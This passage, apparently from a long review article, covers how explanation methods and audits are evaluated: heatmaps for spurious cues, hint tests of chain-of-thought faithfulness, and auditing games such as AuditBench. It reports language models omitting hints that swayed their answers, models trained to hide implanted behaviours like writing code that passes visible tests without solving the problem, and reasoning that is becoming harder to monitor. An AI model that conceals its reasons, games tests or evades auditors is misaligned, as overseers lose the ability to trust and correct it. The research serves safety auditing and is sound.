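Correct heatmaps helped, but even with perfect ones most participants couldn't say what the AI was looking for. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers with perfect heatmaps (guessing would give 50%), only 12 named the rule. In the least accurate condition, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The simulated AI always used the true signal, and Baer and colleagues leave open whether people would notice flawed reasoning that an explanation shows correctly.

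Uninformative explanations can leave people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation would. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports this from experiments with 1,150 participants, including a task with a classifier biased by its husky and wolf photographs.

Accurate extra information can also increase trust in a flawed model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. It is 93.7% accurate, slightly less than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. The researchers showed 83 participants its decisions on eight candidates, with varying amounts of true but irrelevant information, such as accuracy figures, charts of the candidates' grades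 and profiles of similar candidates.

Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Nobody fully identified what the model used, and only three people identified part of it. None of the displays showed which features the model relied on, so the study doesn't test faithful attributions. But a developer could easily present such a display as an explanation.

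### Why most alarms can be wrong

Experiments on matched pairs usually include as many flawed models as sound ones. An auditor in practice may see far fewer flawed models, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be false. Suppose that 5% of models rely on a spurious cue, and that an explanation method leads the auditor to suspect 80% of those models and 40% of the sound ones. These rates are hypothetical, since none of the studies above measured them in real audits.

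Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 40 of those raise an alarm. Of the 950 sound models, 380 raise one too. The probability that a model with an alarm is flawed is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.4} = \frac{40}{420} \approx 9.5\%$$

so more than nine in ten alarms are wrong. The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Share of models flawed | Flawed models detected | Sound models with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
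|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 66.7% |

Detecting every flawed model hardly helps, because false alarms still outnumber correct ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more. A balanced experiment can be misleading because, with equal numbers of flawed and sound models, two thirds of the same method's alarms would be correct, as the last row shows.

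An auditor can also follow up an alarm with a second test. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the laterality markers that their heatmaps had highlighted. If such a test confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, it would leave 38 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so about two thirds of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the auditor would have to edit images for all 420 suspected models, and 12 of the 50 flawed models would still pass.

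## Written explanations from language models given planted hints

A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag, but it can't explain how the tag affected the decision. Language models explain their answers in sentences, so an auditor could in principle read which shortcut a model took. Suppose a model receives an exam question with option C already marked as correct, and it picks C. The explanation "I chose C because the prompt marked it" is faithful, even though the mark is a bad reason to choose C. An explanation that derives C from a textbook principle sounds better, but it is unfaithful if the principle played no part in the choice.

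### Grading reasoning by how sound it looks

A grader who rewards logical and factually correct reasoning will score the textbook derivation above the explanation that exposes the model's flaw. Scoring a flawed model's heatmap by its overlap with the lungs is the same mistake.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five doctors to rate three chatbots' replies to patients' questions for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm. The researchers call these "clinician-rated faithfulness metrics", but a doctor can score a reply on all of them without knowing how the chatbot arrived at it.

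Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to the same mistake when they define faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Under their definition, the steps should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the text should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They note that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all these conditions as jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, no account of a badly reasoned decision could be faithful, however accurate.

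How convincing people find an explanation is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but convincingness did not correlate with how well the explanations let people predict the models' other answers.

### How the hint test works

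The hint test is the written counterpart of planting a watermark in an image. It goes as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a planted hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

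The result is a mention rate:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If the model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 120 of those, the rate is 40%. The other 700 questions don't count. The test gives credit for naming the hint even though the hint is a bad reason for the answer, which avoids the mistake of grading explanations on soundness.

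In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with planted hints. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, every example in the prompt had its correct option in the same position. The models then often chose that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

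In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

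### Results from 2026

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to an answer hinted in the text 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

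DeepSeek-R1's mention rate in this test was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% found earlier. Young suggests that this rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated. Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% in another test. Mention rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

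An evaluator who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short reply to such a prompt may not include reasons.

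Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86–92% correctly. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option as correct, they chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers counted these mentions with a keyword search, which could have missed subtle ones but agreed with their own reading in spot checks.

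In practice, a misleading cue may come from an email or web page that the model looks up, not from the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

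They counted an explanation as faithful only if the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than mentioning the user's views. If $c$ is the share of answers that match the user's views and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share of silent matches is

$$u = c\,(1 - v)$$

For example, if $c = 0.5$ and $v = 0.6$, 20% of all answers silently match. In all 15 models, $v$ was lower when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for a summary. Silent matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool output.

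Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them. But in four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent matches became more common for cues in the user's message.

Some of the matches where the reasoning doesn't mention the cue may be coincidences. Every question appears once with each of the two possible preferences, so a model that takes a side but ignores the user's preference will match it half the time. Overall, 43–58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by using only questions on which the model was noncommittal without the cue, but a cue could prompt the model to take a side without determining which one. If tool output also influences models less, more of its matches will be coincidental, and in those cases the model would have no decision to follow the cue to report.

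### Pictures with an object removed

For models that take both images and text, the hint can be visual, such as a highlighted region. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work, including a 2025 study by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, which found that these models mention text hints more often than visual ones.

The paper itself removes evidence from pictures instead of adding it. An image editor deletes one object, such as a backpack, and fills in the background. The researchers then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation for either picture mentions the object. They test eight models on more than 5,000 pairs of pictures.

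One of their scores is 1 minus the share of all pairs in which the answer changed and neither explanation mentioned the object. The average was between 0.895 and 0.951, depending on the dataset and the prompt. These high averages are weak evidence of faithfulness, because answers seldom changed. If answers changed in 10% of pairs and no explanation mentioned the object, the score would still be 0.90.

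A more informative score is the correlation between how far the answer probabilities moved and whether the explanation mentioned the object. It averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when they answered first and explained afterwards. These correlations are all weak, as the explanations often left out an object that affected the answer probabilities or mentioned one that didn't.

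### Switches that happen by chance

A switch to the hinted answer is evidence that the model relied on the hint for that question, but models can also give different answers to the same question by chance. Suppose a model ignores the hint and guesses evenly among four options. The probability that it picks another option the first time and the hinted option the second time is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac14$, or about 19%. If it guesses on 100 questions, it will switch to the hinted answer on about 19 by chance. An explanation that omits the hint is right to do so in those cases, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

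As a check in the picture experiment, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When one model reasoned before answering, 8.0% of its answers changed, compared with 13.8% after an object was removed. When it answered first, the figures were 3.6% and 9.4%. Much of the change therefore had nothing to do with the missing object. This could also explain part of the low correlation for reasoning before answering, because random changes in the answer would not tend to coincide with mentions of the object.

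*CRoS* (2026), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, uses a hint test that makes chance switches less likely. It plants only wrong hints and uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Young instead had the models always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness, though any added sentence could still change a close decision. Asking each question several times without the hint would directly measure how often chance switches occur.

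### Mentions that may not count

A model can mention the hint in its explanation without stating that the hint influenced its answer. It might write that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then arrive at C through a faulty derivation. A reader would conclude that the hint made no difference.

Young had two automated judges score the same switches. The lenient one accepted any explanation that matched a phrase on a list and passed the rest to three language models. The strict one, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

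| Hint | Switches | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion appeared in nearly all the relevant explanations, but the strict judge classified only about half as depending on it. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the lenient judge (98.9%) and seventh with the strict one (68.3%).

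Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third judge that uses only the phrase list. This judge's overall rate is 74.4%, compared with 82.6% for the lenient judge and 69.7% for the strict one. For some hints, the judges agreed on individual explanations barely more often than chance would predict. The strict standard is closer to what an auditor needs, but it requires a language model to interpret the text, and nobody labelled the explanations by hand to check its interpretations.

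### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit the hint and still be accurate about the rest of the reasoning. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any readable account has to leave some of it out. They would call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Researchers ran the hint test on three small models. When the models switched their answers, their explanations omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then applied other tests to those explanations. One test replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Another made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, which changed one model's answer in at least half of the cases where the test could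 be run.

These results show that the text often affects the answer, but not that it explains why the model gave that answer. A hint for C could lead the model to write a bogus derivation of C and then take its answer from that derivation. The derivation would pass the ellipsis test, because replacing it would change the answer, but a reader would not learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 explanations was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. Extra explanations hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or in the formatting of the options. They argue that incompleteness explains much of the failure to mention the professor's opinion, because a model that never reports a hint would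 not start to do so on a later attempt.

But a high figure for 16 attempts is compatible with a low one for a single attempt. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user normally sees one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Calling that explanation "incomplete" makes little difference to someone looking for a spurious cue, because the hint changed the answer and so was one of the causes the explanation most needed to include.

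Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger case when they warn against treating one mention rate as a general measure of faithfulness, because rates vary widely between hints. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues add that even a model that always names the planted hint may omit other causes or include steps that had no effect.

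### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think hint tests will become less informative as models get better at resisting hints. The evidence for this is mixed. Afolabi and colleagues tried a positional pattern like the one from 2023, and their three newer models followed it only 1–2% of the time. But the same models usually followed hints that plainly stated the wrong answer.

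Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar inputs. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, sees this answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are its accuracies without and with explanations, the normalised gain is

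$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because they removed a third of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, mostly descriptions of patients, employees and bank customers. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for diabetes predictions (42.8% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

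In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which an autonomous car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

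Any sensible discussion of a patient might help a predictor, so the positive gains don't prove that the explanations describe the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
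| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage was small, though, because explanations from a model with no access to the reasoning being explained provided about nine tenths of the gain.

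The test can also miss a spurious cue if the altered inputs rarely change it. Suppose a model relies on a hospital tag, and only 5 of 100 altered inputs add or remove the tag. An explanation that omits the tag but is right about everything else could let the predictor get the other 95 right. If accuracy without explanations is 70%, the gain is $0.25/0.30$, or 83%, which is a very high score for an explanation that omits the tag. To test for a particular cue, an evaluator has to include many inputs in which it changes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) measures both the gain and the mention rate on questions with planted hints, so that a good score on one is not mistaken for a good score on the other.

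### Shorter reasoning and less predictable answers

Long chains of thought are expensive, so developers train models to reason more briefly. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues examined whether this training makes the reasoning less faithful. They trained three models with three shortening methods and compared the resulting 15 settings with the original models.

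The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help anyone predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Changes in the gain correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with changes in reasoning length (0.46). One method shortened a model's reasoning by 65% and slightly raised the gain, from 29.8% to 33.1%.

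In the clearest case, the original model diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from glucose level, and its explanations gave glucose as the reason. After training, its answers were less consistent, but its explanations still gave glucose as the main factor. The gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A low gain can therefore mean that the model has become erratic, which is a fault in the model and also limits what any explanation could achieve.

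Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues, such as a claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favour a wrong diagnosis, and had a monitor check the chain of thought for the cues' influence. Detection mostly held up when the chain of thought was shortened, unless the shortening was extreme. This may be because a model can admit to a cue in one sentence, even when explaining the diagnosis takes thousands of words.

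On altered inputs where the model's answer changed, even the original models' explanations lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2–3 percentage points, whereas knowing the model's most common answers would have raised it by 6–10 points. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by making predictors more confident that an answer would stay the same, but finding spurious cues requires knowing what would change it.

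### The dispute over whether written reasoning explains

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision without further checks. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

A study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also found a mismatch between the model's explanation and its internal activity. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers with a calculation. When asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A hint test would not have found this mismatch, because the question contained no planted hint.

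Other evidence in the dispute is weaker than it looks. Afolabi and colleagues took medical questions and removed, one at a time, the details that the model's reasoning had cited. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and they concluded that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But removing one symptom changes nothing if another is enough for the same diagnosis. Removal tests of heatmaps have the same problem, as does the test used by Barez and colleagues, which treats a step as irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged.

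Much of the disagreement is about what the explanations are for. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations are useful on average, but acknowledge that this may not be good enough where safety depends on the worst case. Barez and colleagues want to keep chains of thought for communication and for monitoring, where partial disclosure can still reveal misconduct. How much it reveals depends on the case. Gema and colleagues had a language model look for answers tailored to the user, and letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved detection only slightly when the cue was in the user's message, and not measurably when the cue came from a tool.

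The best argument for relying on a model's written reasoning applies to hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation, and the model has less room to decide on some other basis. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens the argument. It also means mention rates measured on written chains of thought may not apply when models write little or nothing.

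## Evaluation designs that reward exposing a flaw

Evaluators who compare explanation methods usually recommend the one with the highest score. If the score is meant to help people find flawed models, it should be highest for a method that exposes real flaws without reporting false ones. Several common evaluation designs rank a different method first.

### Three explanation methods and three scoring rules

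Suppose an evaluator has a set of pneumonia detectors. Half are sound and rely on the lungs, and half are flawed and rely on a hospital tag. Every test X-ray shows both. The evaluator compares three explanation methods, each of which puts 0.9 of its attribution on one feature and 0.1 on the other:

- The faithful method highlights whichever feature the detector relies on.
- "Always lungs" highlights the lungs for every detector.
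- "Always tag" highlights the tag for every detector.

The table gives their average scores under three rules.

| Scoring rule | Faithful | Always lungs | Always tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the lungs, all detectors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Overlap with the tag, flawed detectors only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Overlap with the feature the detector relies on, matched pairs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap with the lungs puts "always lungs" first, as in the earlier corner-patch example, because the faithful method scores only 0.1 on flawed detectors.

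Many planted-cue experiments test only flawed detectors and score explanations by how much they overlap with the tag. This gives full credit for exposing the flaw, but a method that always highlights the tag scores as well as a faithful one, because the experiments include no sound detector that ignores the tag. Such scoring would also have favoured guided backpropagation, the method most prone to false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' tests on hand X-rays.

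Only the rule with matched pairs puts the faithful method alone in first place. Under this rule, no method that ignores the detector can score above 0.5. If a method always puts a share $w$ of its attribution on the tag and the rest on the lungs, it scores $w$ on the flawed detector and $1-w$ on the sound one, which averages to

$$\frac{w + (1 - w)}{2} = 0.5$$

This scoring works only if flawed and sound detectors carry equal weight. If only 5% of the detectors were flawed, "always lungs" would score 0.86, almost as much as the faithful method's 0.90. An evaluator with unequal numbers of each should therefore average the scores for flawed and sound detectors separately, then combine the two averages with equal weight.

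Matched pairs take more work than the other designs because the evaluator has to train both models and verify that only one relies on the cue. The score also applies only to the kind of cue tested, such as a tag.

### Partial reliance and comparison models

A model can also rely on a cue only partly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests this with 11 classifiers, each trained with a planted shortcut at a different rate, from 0% to 100%. Each classifier's gap is its accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on images with the shortcut at the training rate. A classifier that scores 60% on clean images and 95% with the shortcut has a gap of −35 points. The researchers then correlate this gap with the average attribution to real concepts in the images across the 11 classifiers. A faithful method should give real concepts less attribution as the gap becomes more negative.

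A method that produces the same explanation for every classifier gets no credit, because its attributions don't vary. But a correlation ignores the size of the change. If the attribution to real concepts fell in step with the gap, but only from 0.90 to 0.89, the correlation would be perfect even though a person looking at the explanations wouldn't notice the change.

Comparison models can help audit a particular model as well as score explanation methods. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the audited model's heatmaps with those of two other models. One predicts the same label but was trained on data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, is about equally common for each label. The other predicts the attribute itself. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses the same three models to look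 for several shortcuts at once.

The comparison uses partial correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree after accounting for what each shares with the third. Suppose the audited map has a correlation of 0.6 with the attribute map and 0.5 with the balanced map, and those two have a correlation of 0.3. The audited map's partial correlations are then 0.54 with the attribute map and 0.42 with the balanced map, which suggests a shortcut.

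An explanation method that always highlighted the same region would not flag a problem here, because all three maps would be identical. However, the auditor must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it. Arun and colleagues also found with chest X-rays that two networks trained on the same data can produce very different maps by chance, so a small difference between the partial correlations means little.

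### Using the explanation to repair the model

A repair test uses the explanation to fix the model, then measures accuracy on data where the cue no longer correlates with the label. The score doesn't depend on how the heatmaps look, which matters because in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, repairs that greatly improved the heatmaps hardly improved this accuracy.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* applies a repair test to handwritten digits with a watermark on every training image of a 6. The researchers generated explanations for networks trained on these images, removed the parts of the images that the explanations tied most strongly to the watermark, and trained new networks on the cleaned images. They then tested the new networks on images where the watermark was equally common on every digit.

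The paper's own method, DictXAI, did best. It breaks each image into small patterns, such as pen strokes, and scores each one. For all three watermark designs, networks repaired with DictXAI came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean data. Four of the five other methods, including Shapley values for small patches of pixels, did not improve on the unrepaired network for two of the designs.

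This is good evidence that DictXAI is useful for cleaning data, but weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful. The researchers chose what to remove using a mask of the watermark's true location, so nobody had to discover the watermark. They ranked each pixel or pattern by how much of its attribution fell inside the mask, and pixels outside it scored zero. A method that put 90% of its attribution on the digit could therefore still have the watermark's pixels removed first. The test mostly measures whether a method's units separate the watermark cleanly from the digit. With the other methods, removal also left grey patches or distortions in the images, which the new networks may have learned to use.

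Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions had only 1,000 images for training and tuning, and the rarest combination of class and cue made up 1% of them. The score averages the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue, so a network that uses only the cue gets about 50%. Three of the repairs use explanations, and the table includes the two that did best overall.

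| Dataset and spurious cue | Unrepaired | Best repair without explanations | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with a less balanced cue | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
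| Ovarian follicles, follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the cue and penalises sensitivity to it. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) makes small changes to a training image until the network's prediction flips. A "teacher" then classifies the altered image. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data. If the original network's prediction changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" but the teacher still classifies the image as "not smiling", CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the teacher's label.

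A method that always altered the mouth would contribute nothing to this repair, because the teacher would agree that the class had changed and CFKD discards such images. CFKD therefore rewards explanations that expose the flaw. A method that always altered the watermark would also do well on a flawed network, but it wouldn't flip a sound network's answer. Delzer and Bender repaired only flawed networks, so their accuracies don't measure false alarms. Repair tests in general penalize false alarms only lightly, because removing a cue that the model ignores reduces accuracy only slightly.

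Most repairs also need labels that show which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. For some of the others, getting usable labels took so much tuning that they doubt someone who didn't know the cue could have done it. On the ovarian follicle images, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Such comparisons are noisy because most of the validation sets used to choose settings had only two images for each of the rarest combinations.

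### Auditing games and AuditBench

Some flaws, such as a language model's habit of flattering its users or favouring one country's interests, don't correspond to any region of the input, so a heatmap would be a poor way to show them. In an auditing game, researchers train such a habit into a model on purpose, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. A tool scores well if it helps them name the implanted behaviour, so making the model look sensible doesn't raise its score. In one 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

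In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 behaviours. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

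The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess. A milder form of this training used only examples of not confessing, while a stronger form also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two forms of secrecy training give 56 models.

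The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

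| What the investigator has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

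In text completion, the target model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. All three can make the model reveal things it learned not to say as an assistant, but they helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts. On its own, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

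Tools that read or change the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Honesty steering, which alters the internal activity to make the model more honest, did the most harm. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions.

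Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator fails to use it. For the model that cheats on coding tests, one tool detected internal features related to programming problems and their input formats. The investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. This resembles the user studies in which people saw correct heatmaps but could not say what the model was relying on. A score based on the final guess gives no credit for such evidence. That is fair for measuring whether the tool helps this investigator, but it may underrate how much the tool would help a better one.

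AuditBench only partly solves the problem of constant alarm, because every model has an implanted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. An investigator that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours could ignore the model, always guess the same ten, and be right 71% of the time, more often than investigators using any of the tools. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the list is public, so future investigator models may have seen it in training. Including unaltered models and subtracting marks for wrong guesses would make the score a better measure of what an auditor needs.

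### Whether implanted behaviours resemble natural flaws

The main objection to auditing games is that an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than a flaw that arises by itself. Researchers usually implant a behaviour with brief training on a narrow topic, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this. But implanted behaviours could also be harder to find, because the researchers train the models to hide them, and models have had no such training for most natural flaws.

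Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained small language models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless habits: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all the models showed the habit about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with four tools that read or alter the models' internal activity.

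A tool could succeed or fail on the same habit depending on how the model had learned it. The most realistic training method mixes the habit into the data for an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards, and it often produced the models that were hardest to read. Models that learned the habit by imitating another model's responses were usually harder still. Apart from this, no training method was consistently easier or harder across habits, tools and types of model. If an audit benchmark uses only one training method, a tool could therefore score well because it happens to suit that method.

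Implanting a behaviour can also cause unrelated damage. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (October 2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues used document training to give models four of the AuditBench behaviours. Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being a real person before the training and 55% after it. An auditing tool might distinguish altered models from normal ones by such side effects without detecting the intended behaviour.

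They propose training an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and adding the resulting parameter changes to the finished model. This reduced the figure for Harry Potter to 25%. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, it also weakened the implanted behaviour considerably before the secrecy training. On a scale from 0 to 100, the behaviour scored 42.5 with this method, 74.6 with the usual method and 27.2 in the unaltered model.

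Sheshadri and colleagues respond to such objections by testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training produces flaws most like those of future models. This guards against choosing a tool that works on only one kind, but all 56 of their models still have implanted behaviours. Implanting a behaviour does let the evaluator know the right answer, provided that the training worked.

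### Checking that the behaviour is there

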